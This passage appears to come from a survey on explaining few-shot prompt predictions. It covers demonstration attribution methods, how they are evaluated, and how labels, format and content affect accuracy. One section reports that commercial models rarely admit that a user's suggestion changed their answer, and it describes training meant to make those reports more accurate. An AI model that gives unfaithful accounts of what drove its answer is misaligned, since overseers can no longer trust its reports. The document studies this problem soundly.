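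The average gain is 17.9 percentage points. In the matching experiment on open models, five of the 20 labels were wrong, and if the same was true here, much of the gain probably came from dropping the mislabeled demonstrations. That should help any model, because the errors are in the prompt. Similarly, putting the demonstrations in a better order gained 2 to 3 points when three labels were wrong, but gave no consistent gain when all were right. The transfer is useful for cleaning up prompts, but it is weak evidence that Vicuna's scores explain a particular prediction by GPT-3.5.

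### If the model isn't doing regression

DETAIL's formula describes a ridge regression on the model's vectors, but the paper never directly tests whether the model behaves like one. If it doesn't, the scores show which demonstrations would matter to a different classifier built from the same vectors. For example, if the model simply repeats the last label, D4 alone determines the answer, but DETAIL could give D2 and D4 equal scores because both pair a complaint with "bar". The scores could still help find wrong labels, since scores from most reasonable classifiers would.

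The regression also treats the vectors as fixed, but in a transformer, removing D2 can change the vectors at the arrows of D3, D4 and the query. The scores could therefore be wrong even if the model's final step were a regression.

The closest thing to a test of the assumption is an experiment with Mamba-2.8B, which uses no attention. Removing high-scoring demonstrations still hurt accuracy, but self-influence found wrong labels hardly better than chance on both film-review tasks, and choosing demonstrations for the news task worked poorly. The researchers suggest that the model was too small. Because Mamba differs from the other models in both size and design, these results can't show whether regression describes transformers well.

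A simple check is to compare the regression's prediction for the query, $m_q\cdot\beta$, with the model's answer over many prompts. Where they disagree, the scores can't explain the answer. Even where they agree, the regression and the model may have reached the same label from different evidence, so one should still remove the highest-scoring demonstrations and measure the margin again.

### Asking the model what it used

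The method that takes the least computation is to add a line to the prompt asking the model which information its answer depended on. This requires no access to weights or probabilities. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurate such reports are for outside information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or a search result. It does not test few-shot demonstrations.

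They compared each report with the result of removing the information. For every question, they sampled one answer with the information and four without it. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They left out cases with exactly two matches among the four answers without the information.

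Their main measure, balanced accuracy, averages how often the model reports an influence when the information had one and how often it reports none when the information had none. A model that always reports an influence, or never does, scores 0.50.

On 1,708 questions with user suggestions, 11 leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that made no difference. Reports from models without special training are therefore poor evidence of influence.

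### Training on counterfactual labels

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to report more accurately, with a method called CREDIT. It takes a model's own response, keeps the reasoning and the answer, and rewrites only the last line to match the result of the removal test. The line names the source if the information was influential and otherwise reads "none". No human has to label anything. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on user suggestions:

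| Version | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Others wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Instruction that states the removal criterion | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The shuffled labels show that practice in writing the line doesn't explain the gain. The model trained on its reasoning is the most surprising case, because its reasoning text identified influence with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 but its final line never reflected this. The other three models' scores rose from 0.60–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

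A simple rule can achieve some of this without asking the model anything. It credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and scores 0.76 to 0.89 because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. A harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, which reduces the rule to chance. On three question sets, three of the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82 on this test, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 before training. Training therefore taught them something about influence beyond whether the answer matches the suggestion.

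The reports still don't show that a model can observe its own workings. A classifier that sees only the question and the suggestion can predict fairly well which suggestions will be influential, and a trained model may be making a better prediction of the same kind. So Zhou and colleagues claim that the reports are accurate, not that the model introspects. In 48 of the 50 cases of false credit they examined, the model would have given the same answer anyway.

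The skill also transfers unevenly to other sources. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in question metadata, which were not in its training data, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the accuracy of its reports about search results from 0.72 to 0.53. When two sources supported different answers, the full training raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75. A model trained this way could easily give unreliable reports about demonstrations, which look different from all of these sources.

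Rerunning the model is still much more accurate when possible. One extra answer generated without the suggestion reproduced the influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to make each label. The removal test used for training can also miss the influence of redundant demonstrations, as leave-one-out does, so a perfectly trained model could report that it relied on neither D2 nor D4.

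## Testing an attribution against known answers

CREDIT took its correct answers from removal tests, so any mistake in those tests was counted as correct. Every check of an attribution method has this problem because, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, there is no true attribution to compare the scores with. Most researchers therefore test scores against ablations, but a few have built prompts in which they know beforehand which part should matter.

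### Why ablation tests are circular

The two most common tests remove words in order of their scores. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the answer's probability as the highest-scoring words disappear one after another. Sufficiency is the average fall when only the highest-scoring words remain. For a text $x$ of $L$ words, with $f$ as the probability of the answer,

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\text{without top } l})\bigr], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\text{only top } l})\bigr]$$

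A good attribution has a high comprehensiveness $\kappa$ and a low sufficiency $\sigma$.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that one can simply search for the scores that do best on such a test. For some tests the search is unnecessary. Leave-one-out, which no method can beat on the top-1 drop, also gets a perfect 1 on the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of single removals. For $\kappa - \sigma$ they searched for the best order of the words, using a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa and film-review sentences of 19 words on average:

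| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

No method can beat leave-one-out when a test removes one word at a time, but it ranks fifth on this test, which removes words together and so exposes redundancy. Zhou and Shah add that, conversely, one can invent a test on which any given attribution method ranks first, such as one that measures closeness to that method's own scores.

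They are not very worried by this. The scores from their search also did well on several other measures, and they recommend using those scores. But doing better on an ablation test is weak evidence that a method is better in general. The test is more useful for checking an approximation. Someone who used gradients to estimate the effect of deleting each demonstration, in order to save model runs, can delete a few demonstrations and see how far off the estimates were.

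The scores on these tests also depend on how a model treats fragments of text. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on the full text, 0.7 on the highlighted words alone and 0.4 on everything else. With a single cut-off, comprehensiveness is 0.4, sufficiency is 0.1 and the difference is 0.3. If another model gave the same answer with the same highlighted words, but assigned it a probability of 1 on those words alone and 0 on everything else, the difference would be 1. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that improves both scores by changing the model's confidence while keeping its predictions and explanations the same.

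*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a problem specific to large language models. When the important words are removed, the model may still give the same answer based on what it learned in training, and the test then marks the attribution as wrong. The model may also refuse to answer if the input is strange enough, and the refusal looks like a large effect.

Even random scores can do well on a test that doesn't control how much text is removed. One test, which Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent, treats each token's score as the probability of keeping that token and measures how close the output stays to the original. Methods with higher average scores keep more text and so do better. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran this test on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random scores ranked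 second out of eight methods, keeping about 80 words per review, while the gradient methods kept about 20.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to some power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. Over five datasets and two models, random scores then came last, as they should. In the mirror-image test, which removes the high-scoring tokens, they still beat three of the eight other methods on one model and two on the other. ReAGent came just above random on the first test, so its good results in its own paper may owe something to the amount of text it kept. (Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save time, which may have hurt it.)

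### One decisive demonstration

Researchers can instead plant a known answer. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey recommend adding a word to the training data that gives away the label, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and checking whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. Other researchers used the same principle when they hid malicious instructions and passwords in long documents.

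Planting is harder in a few-shot prompt, where a good answer usually draws on several demonstrations. One solution is to make all but one of them ambiguous. The demonstrations in the running example are already ambiguous. Both "foo" sentences are praise and contain the word "and", which neither "bar" sentence contains, so a model could have learned that either praise or the word "and" means "foo". The query gets "bar" under both rules. A fifth demonstration, "The soup was cold and salty → bar", would rule out the "and" rule. It would then determine the right answer to a new query such as "The staff greeted us warmly", which is "foo" by the praise rule and "bar" by the "and" rule.

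Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, built five tasks this way:

| Task | Rule A | Rule B | Fits both rules | Decisive demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Copy the letter in a fixed place, here the third | Copy the letter that differs from the rest | a a b a → b | k i k k → k (A) or i (B) |
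| Add-or-multiply | Add two letters | Double the number of letters | aa → aaaa | vvv → five v's (A) or six (B) |
| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city | like + city → True | like + animal → True (A) or False (B) |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the first word is "The" | The + "-ing" verb → True | A + "-ing" verb → True (A) or False (B) |
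| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case | Title case with adjective → True | Lower case with adjective → True (A) or False (B) |

A sixth task, associative recall, is simpler. The prompt pairs words with digits, the query repeats one of the words, and the decisive demonstration is the one containing that word.

Each task had 360 questions, and in the five ambiguous tasks each rule was correct half the time. The decisive demonstration could appear anywhere except first, because there it would look ambiguous and the second demonstration would settle the rule. Prompts had 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral 7B.

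The design works only if the model uses the decisive demonstration. To make that likely, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each task, using 1,200 prompts made from different words, except for the largest Gemma on associative recall, which it could already do. Afterwards the models answered 85.5% to 100% of the questions correctly, and without demonstrations they did no better than chance on the five ambiguous tasks. Ye and colleagues dropped every question a model got wrong. Models without the extra training showed similar patterns, with lower scores on the last three tasks in the table.

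An attribution method passes the stricter test if it ranks the decisive demonstration first, and the looser test if it ranks that demonstration in the top two. The looser test is fair because the model has to compare the decisive demonstration with at least one other. Random guessing passes the stricter and looser tests 10% and 20% of the time, respectively, with ten demonstrations, and 1% and 2% of the time with 100.

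### Which methods found it

Erasure, which here means masking a whole demonstration from every layer, generally did best. Ye and colleagues regard this result mostly as a check on their design, because they built the questions to be unanswerable without the decisive demonstration.

Among the methods that need only gradients, the plain gradient norm usually ranked first, especially on the looser test. Multiplying the gradient by the input did not substantially improve the results. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the length of a token's starting vector mostly reflects things like how common the word is, which doesn't help with random letters and words. Integrated gradients did worst of the gradient methods on all six tasks. The researchers suspect this is because the intermediate prompts on the path from zero vectors to the real prompt no longer define the same task. Starting the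 path from padding tokens instead made the results worse.

The comparison is less fair to integrated gradients than it seems, because that method scored each token's effect on the right answer alone. The other three scored the effect on the right answer relative to the effect on the foil, the answer under the rival rule. A demonstration that made both answers more likely without favoring either would have scored highly under integrated gradients.

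Attention weights, summed over the tokens of each demonstration, generally failed to reach high accuracy. Asking the model also generally failed, except in some settings, such as associative recall with the larger models. Picking the demonstration whose spelling was closest to the query and its answer was a fairly strong baseline, though the gradient norm often beat it. No method did well on verb-object, tense-article or pos-title. Several also failed often on associative recall, where one demonstration explicitly contains the answer.

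Gradient methods were less accurate on larger models, while the models' own reports became more accurate. The reports may have improved because Ye and colleagues gave the model the correct answer and asked it to name the single most helpful demonstration. A capable model can work that out regardless of what it relied on when it answered. Longer prompts had the opposite effect on Gemma 2 2B. As the prompt grew from 10 to 100 demonstrations, the model's reports got steadily worse, but the gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved, even though the chance of a correct random guess fell tenfold. Ye and colleagues describe no such trends with model size for erasure or attention.

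The position of the decisive demonstration also affected how well the methods identified it. On verb-object, erasure and the gradient norm did better when it was near the beginning of the prompt, and on associative recall, integrated gradients did better when it was near the end.

All the methods did worse when the model reasoned first. Ye and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B ten add-or-multiply demonstrations, let it write out its reasoning, and scored only the final answer:

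| Method | Ranked first | In the top two | Share of score on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 20% | |

Erasure did no better than guessing, probably because the written reasoning stayed in the context and hid the demonstrations' influence.

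### When removal changes nothing

Erasure also failed when no reasoning was involved. With Gemma 2 2B, it ranked the decisive demonstration in the top two only 52% to 59% of the time on four of the five ambiguous tasks. It should have found that demonstration every time, because the question can't be answered without it.

Ye and colleagues found the cause by leaving the decisive demonstration out and checking which rule the model followed:

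| Task | Correct without it, when rule A is right | Correct without it, when rule B is right | Erasure, top two | Erasure, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Verb-object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Pos-title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 51.1% |

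On linear-or-distinct, when all the demonstrations are ambiguous, the model nearly always copies the letter in the fixed place. When that rule is correct, removing the decisive demonstration doesn't change the answer, so erasure can't identify that demonstration as decisive.

Ye and colleagues don't calculate how large this effect should be, but we can estimate it roughly. If erasure always ranks the decisive demonstration first on the half of the questions where the default is wrong, and ranks the demonstrations at random on the other half, it should put the decisive one in the top two in 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% of cases, and first in 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%. The observed figures for linear-or-distinct are 58.2% and 56.0%. With 180 questions in the random half, chance could easily produce differences of this size between the estimated and observed figures.

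The estimate is too high for verb-object and tense-article. Erasure ranked the decisive demonstration first in 50.3% and 50.0% of cases, respectively, which leaves almost no successes for the half where the default was right. In that half, removing the decisive demonstration seems to have affected the answer slightly less than removing an ordinary one.

Erasure succeeded 59% of the time on pos-title and 93% on add-or-multiply, although the model's default looks about equally weak on both, roughly two to one. The difference may come from how confident the model was, which the accuracy figures don't measure. If it was unsure on every add-or-multiply prompt, removing the decisive demonstration would lower the probability of the right answer a lot even without changing the answer, and erasure would detect it. If it was confident on every pos-title prompt, but in rule A on some and rule B on others,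 erasure would miss about half. This explanation would fit the numbers, but it is a guess.

The decisive demonstration controls the answer, even where removing it has no effect. Gemma 2 2B got 98% to 100% of the full prompts right, whichever rule was correct, so changing that demonstration's label to fit the rival rule should change the answer almost every time. Without the demonstration, the model falls back on its default, which can give the same answer, but the opposite label overrides that default.

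A part of the prompt can thus determine which answer the evidence supports without changing the output. Whether a near-zero erasure score is then a mistake depends on how the score is used. It correctly indicates that the demonstration can be deleted to shorten the prompt, at least for this query, but it is misleading for checking whether the answer follows from the prompt, because that depends on the demonstration. Ye and colleagues' answer key tests the second use, so 58% does not measure how well erasure finds the parts that change the output. A fairer table would separate the questions where the default was right from those where it was wrong.

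Made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" don't prevent this, because a model can still prefer one kind of rule to another.

### Testing with edits that read naturally

The other weakness of ablation tests is that the altered inputs can be unlike those the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. By this standard, gradients fail the first condition and the usual removal methods fail the second.

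The editor models of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh are an attempt to get around the second condition without retraining the model. The test has four steps:

1. An attribution method scores the tokens of a text that Gemma 2B has classified.
2. The top 10% of the tokens become blanks.
3. The editor fills the blanks so that the text fits the foil, the runner-up label.
4. If Gemma's answer doesn't change, the share of blanks rises by another 10%, up to 50%.

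The method that needs the fewest blanks wins. The test used 200 texts from each of three datasets and three different editors, with between 1.4 and 6 billion weights. Here is the average share of tokens blanked, averaged again over the three editors (lower is better):

| Method | Fine-tuned Gemma, film reviews (SST-2) | General Gemma, film reviews (SST-2) | General Gemma, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
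| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 41.2% | 44.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Input times gradient | 41.0% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.0% | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| Random | 45.0% | 44.6% | 43.1% |

For the fine-tuned model on film reviews, the gradient norm and leave-one-out were clearly better than random. For the general model, their lead shrank to about three points, and on news topics no method consistently beat random. The 50% limit hides some of the differences, because every text whose label never changed counts as 50%.

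The gradient norm ranked near the top here and in Ye and colleagues' test, but last among the real methods in Zhou and Shah's. The three tests use different criteria. A large gradient marks a place where changing the text would have a large effect in some direction, which is what an editor needs, but in a removal test a method scores lower if it picks words that opposed the answer.

Integrated gradients did badly in both tests, but there is again reason for caution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled the scores of only this method and Kernel SHAP before subtracting the foil's scores, and this rescaling can reverse which label a token appears to favour. They also used only five steps to approximate the integral.

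The choice of replacement mattered much less for the fine-tuned model, where deletion, masking and the editors all ranked the attribution methods similarly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to the style of a text. A removal test that works well on a fine-tuned classifier may therefore be unreliable on a general model.

None of these texts contained demonstrations. To use the test on a few-shot prompt, one would have to decide which parts the editor may rewrite. If the editor could change the query, the easiest edit would usually be to turn the complaint into praise, which would not show how the demonstrations affect the prediction.

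### A checklist for judging an attribution

1. *Compare it with random scores.* Run the same test on random rankings that change the same amount of text. With four demonstrations, a random ranking puts the right one first a quarter of the time, so a method has to succeed on at least nine of 20 prompts before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

2. *Try a control of the same class.* Run the same-class swap on the demonstration with the highest score. If the margin moves as much as it does when the class changes, the score reflects the particular wording and not the class.

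3. *Use two kinds of change.* Remove the demonstration, and separately give it the opposite label. A large effect from the second and none from the first suggests a default rule or another demonstration that does the same work. If two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both explain the same output in the same units, then that both mean the same thing by an absent part, and then how large each method's approximation error is. Only a disagreement that survives all three checks is worth reporting as one.

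4. *Change the order and the wording.* Move the demonstration to another place and score it again, then paraphrase it and do the same. A score that depends on position may be perfectly accurate for the original prompt, since order really can affect the answer. But it doesn't support a claim that the content of the demonstration was responsible.

5. *Measure the winner again on a fresh sample.* Scores based on sampled answers or sampled orders contain noise, and picking the highest of them picks out the luckiest. If 16 demonstrations have no effect at all and each score has a standard error of 0.2 nats, the highest will still be about 0.35 nats on average. New samples for that one demonstration would bring it back towards zero. The same goes for choices of method, foil and threshold, which should be made on one set of prompts and tested on another.

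## What the measurements show about labels, format, content and order

Most experiments on few-shot classification change one part of every prompt in a dataset and report how much accuracy falls. Accuracy is a coarse measure because an edit can change the margin without changing the answer. For example, if an edit lowered the margin for "bar" from 1.39 nats to 0.39, the model would still answer "bar". So a small fall in accuracy is only weak evidence that a part doesn't matter, although a large fall is good evidence that it does.

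### Random labels

In 2022, researchers disagreed about whether demonstrations need correct labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy depended more on which labels appeared, what kind of text the inputs were, and the format. When the model had no other way to know the possible labels, even random English words in the label position worked much better than no labels.

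Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that this insensitivity is not consistent across experimental settings.

With two classes, half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance, so on average random labels remove the evidence in the pairings, whereas wrong labels supply opposite evidence. How much accuracy falls with random labels depends on whether the model can do the task without that evidence. It usually can when it sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative", but with "foo" and "bar", accuracy should fall to about 50%. Gao and Gao used made-up labels like these, which may be why changing the class of one sentence moved their margins so much.

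Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested random labels on a task with four of them: "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish". Each prompt had eight demonstrations and a query describing a dog. The table gives the accuracy and the average probability of "dog":

| Labels in the demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and balanced | 78%, 0.33 | 78%, 0.56 | 92%, 0.82 |
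| Random | 46%, 0.23 | 73%, 0.46 | 45%, 0.31 |
| "Dog" left out | 1%, 0.04 | 44%, 0.35 | 46%, 0.41 |
| All "cat" | 0%, 0.05 | 0%, 0.01 | 0%, 0.01 |

Random labels lowered Llama's score by only 5 points but lowered the other two models' scores by 32 and 47. These results fit Yoo and colleagues' position better than the finding Liu cites, that random labels barely hurt performance.

Without demonstrations, all three models gave "dog" a probability of 0.002 or less, but Pythia ranked it above the other three labels 80% of the time and Llama 95% of the time. Correct demonstrations made the label a likely next word without improving the choice between labels. These demonstrations would therefore get a lot of credit in an attribution of the class-token probability, but might get none in an attribution of the margin.

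### When every demonstration has the same label

Liu's main experiment used two labels, "dog" and "cat", and six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on dog queries was 0% or 1% for five models and 12% for the sixth. With balanced labels it was 51% to 86%. Liu also tested three of the models on three other tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and accuracy fell by 64 to 100 percentage points for every combination of model and task.

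These figures count only the queries whose right answer is the missing label. A model that always answers "cat" scores 0% on dog queries and 100% on cat queries, so its overall accuracy would be 50% on an equal mix of the two. The result is better described as copying the only label in the prompt than as doing worse than chance. The same thing happens when all the labels are "dog" and the queries are about cats.

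A single demonstration with a different label can make a large difference. Qwen3-8B got 42% of dog queries right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none right when all eight were "cat". Leave-one-out would give the single "dog" demonstration a high score and each of the seven "cat" demonstrations a low one, although the seven together account for most of the errors.

Liu also used made-up labels. When every demonstration had the label "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability above 0.92. When the labels came from a set of five nonsense words, those words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as an exhaustive list of possible answers, which overrides the meaning of the query.

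The evidence that models treat the demonstrated labels as exhaustive is mixed. In the four-label task, "dog" was about as improbable with no demonstrations, so the nonsense labels may simply not have made it likely. The row with "dog" left out is a better test. Its demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", but Llama and Qwen still gave "dog" probabilities of 0.35 and 0.41, apparently because they inferred that the answers were animals. Only Pythia came close to treating the demonstrated labels as the full list.

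Part of the effect is a constant preference for the demonstrated label, which contextual calibration can remove. This standard correction measures the model's label probabilities for an empty query such as "N/A" and uses them to adjust its real answers. It raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the dog-or-cat task from 0% to 60%. Liu attributes the remaining 40-point shortfall to an effect that calibration can't fix, but this model got only 56% with balanced labels in the main experiment, so calibration may have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

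Two-word labels show that demonstrations can influence the form of an answer separately from its content. After demonstrations labelled "very positive", Pythia-1B gave "very" a probability of 0.77, up from less than 0.001 without demonstrations, a gain of at least 6.6 nats. The probability of "positive" after "very" was 0.80 with these demonstrations and 0.06 with ones labelled "very negative", a difference of 2.6 nats. An attribution of the whole label's log-probability would therefore mostly explain the word "very".

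The six models in the main experiment were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points on plain prompts. Using a chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These results are a reason to check for unbalanced labels, but not a basis for predicting how a large current chat model would behave.

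### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A demonstration can also do harm when its label is right. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited sentences so that their sentiment changed, and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", and its label changed from positive to negative. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. The researchers replaced a random share of the demonstrations with edited ones, 100 times for each share, and tested the models on ordinary sentences:

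| Model | No demonstrations | None edited | Half edited | Three quarters edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
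| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

With only edited demonstrations, the smaller models did worse than with no demonstrations. The largest models in the newer families hardly changed, but size doesn't fully explain the results, since Llama 2 70B fell to 87.6% and Llama 2 13B only to 97.3%. The test is also easy and small. The accuracies without demonstrations are consistent with a test set of about 110 sentences.

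As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced demonstration inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". With all 32 replaced, Llama 2 7B still got 85.6% and Llama 3.1 8B got 95.1%. Correct but edited examples hurt these models much more than irrelevant ones did, so the edited examples did more than dilute the good ones.

One possible reason is that the edited demonstrations are ambiguous. "I can't say that this film is wonderful → negative" fits both the rule "judge the whole sentence" and the rule "give the opposite of the strongest word". A model that picks up the second rule will label an ordinary compliment negative. Qiu and colleagues similarly propose that negation in many demonstrations can make reversal look like part of the task.

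When the same prompts were tested on edited queries, switching from ordinary to edited demonstrations raised accuracy for 11 of 15 models, for example from 48.0% to 88.7% for Llama 2 7B. This supports the idea that demonstrations help most when they resemble the query. But accuracy fell for three models, including the smallest Gemma 4 and the smallest Qwen3.5, so a mismatch between demonstrations and queries can't be the full explanation.

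A negative attribution score is not evidence that a demonstration's label is wrong. Qiu and colleagues score a demonstration's usefulness by leave-one-out, as the rise in average error over many queries when it is removed. The same correct demonstration can have a positive score for one kind of query and a negative score for another.

Their analysis also suggests how badly leave-one-out could miss the problem. Suppose the edited demonstrations hold a share $\rho$ of the model's total weight on demonstrations, and one of them has weight $w$. Removing it changes the share to

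$$\rho' = \frac{\rho - w}{1 - w}$$

With 24 of 32 demonstrations edited and equal weights, removing one edited demonstration lowers the share from 75% to 74.2%. Given how steeply Llama 2 7B's accuracy changes around that point, this would raise accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. If all 32 are edited, the share stays at 100% whichever one we remove, so the formula predicts no leave-one-out effect for any demonstration, even though together they lower accuracy by 43 points. Replacing several demonstrations with ordinary ones would reveal the cause.

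The effect of an edited sentence also depends on how closely it resembles the original. When the researchers paired short originals such as "this film is wonderful" with long edited versions, a small share of edited demonstrations harmed performance less. In a separate test on maths problems, they added irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations but left the solutions unchanged. On the harder problems, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger Llama 2 models did not get worse.

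### Which positions the query has to read

Bai and colleagues studied the parts of a demonstration separately by hiding one kind of token from the query at a time. They always left the instruction and the label tokens visible. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and the six datasets covered news topics (AGNews), encyclopedia entries in 14 classes (DBPedia), film reviews, question types and two tests of whether one statement follows from another. The table gives average accuracy. Its last column shows results with the line breaks left visible, taken from an appendix to the full version of the paper.

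| Model | Nothing hidden | Content words hidden | Template hidden | Template hidden except line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.1% | 34.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 72.8% | 37.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 70.6% | 38.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 80.1% | 48.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | 66.9% | 37.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | 72.3% | 40.1% | 71.2% |
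| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | 79.6% | 57.3% | 76.4% |

Hiding content words from the query lowered accuracy by at most 3.8 points, and Llama 13B did marginally better with them hidden. For the first four models in the table, accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower when the researchers deleted these words, because other positions could no longer absorb their information.

The result for the template needs more care. Bai and colleagues conclude that template tokens matter most, and hiding them did cost 23 to 38 points in the main test. But that test also hid the line breaks, and with these visible the cost was only about 2 to 18 points. (The caption of the appendix table says that the line breaks were hidden. The accompanying text says the opposite, and results from larger test sets match the text.)

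The main test may also have hidden stopwords, such as commas and "the". With only the template hidden, the query should be able to attend to both content words and stopwords. In another condition, it should be able to attend only to content words. Yet the two sets of results are identical to a tenth of a point on all six datasets for OpenLlama 3B, and on four of the six for both Llama 2 models. Two different masks are unlikely to produce the same accuracy so often, so the most likely explanation is that many of the runs labelled "template hidden" also hid the stopwords. If so, Llama 2 7B's recovery from 37.9% to 63.0% could come from the line breaks, the stopwords or both.

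Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B, which they tested on three of the datasets. Its accuracy was 81.4% with the template hidden and 85.6% with the content words hidden, but 18.0% when it could read only content words, labels and the instruction. These results also contain a duplicate, since hiding both stopwords and content words gives exactly the same accuracy on all three datasets as hiding content words alone. The data support the claim that a query can do without reading content words directly if it can read some of the tokens around them. They don't show that it needs "Article:" or "Answer:" in particular.

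The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, because the prompts contain about four times as many content tokens as template tokens. When the query could attend to only 40 tokens of one kind, plus the labels, Llama 2 7B averaged 66.1% with template tokens, 66.7% with stopwords and 48.4% with content words.

Some of the largest losses seem to have occurred because the model didn't produce a label at all. With the template hidden, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9% on news topics, where guessing among the four topics would give about 25%. News topics and DBPedia together account for 23 of the 33 points it lost on average. The model may still have encoded information about the class but output a word that wasn't one of the labels.

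The fall to 0% when Bai and colleagues deleted the whole template was mainly a failure of this kind, since restoring the last token reversed it. But the template in the demonstrations matters too. When the researchers deleted it only from the demonstrations, the four models they tested scored 17% to 63%, compared with 58% to 82% on the full prompts.

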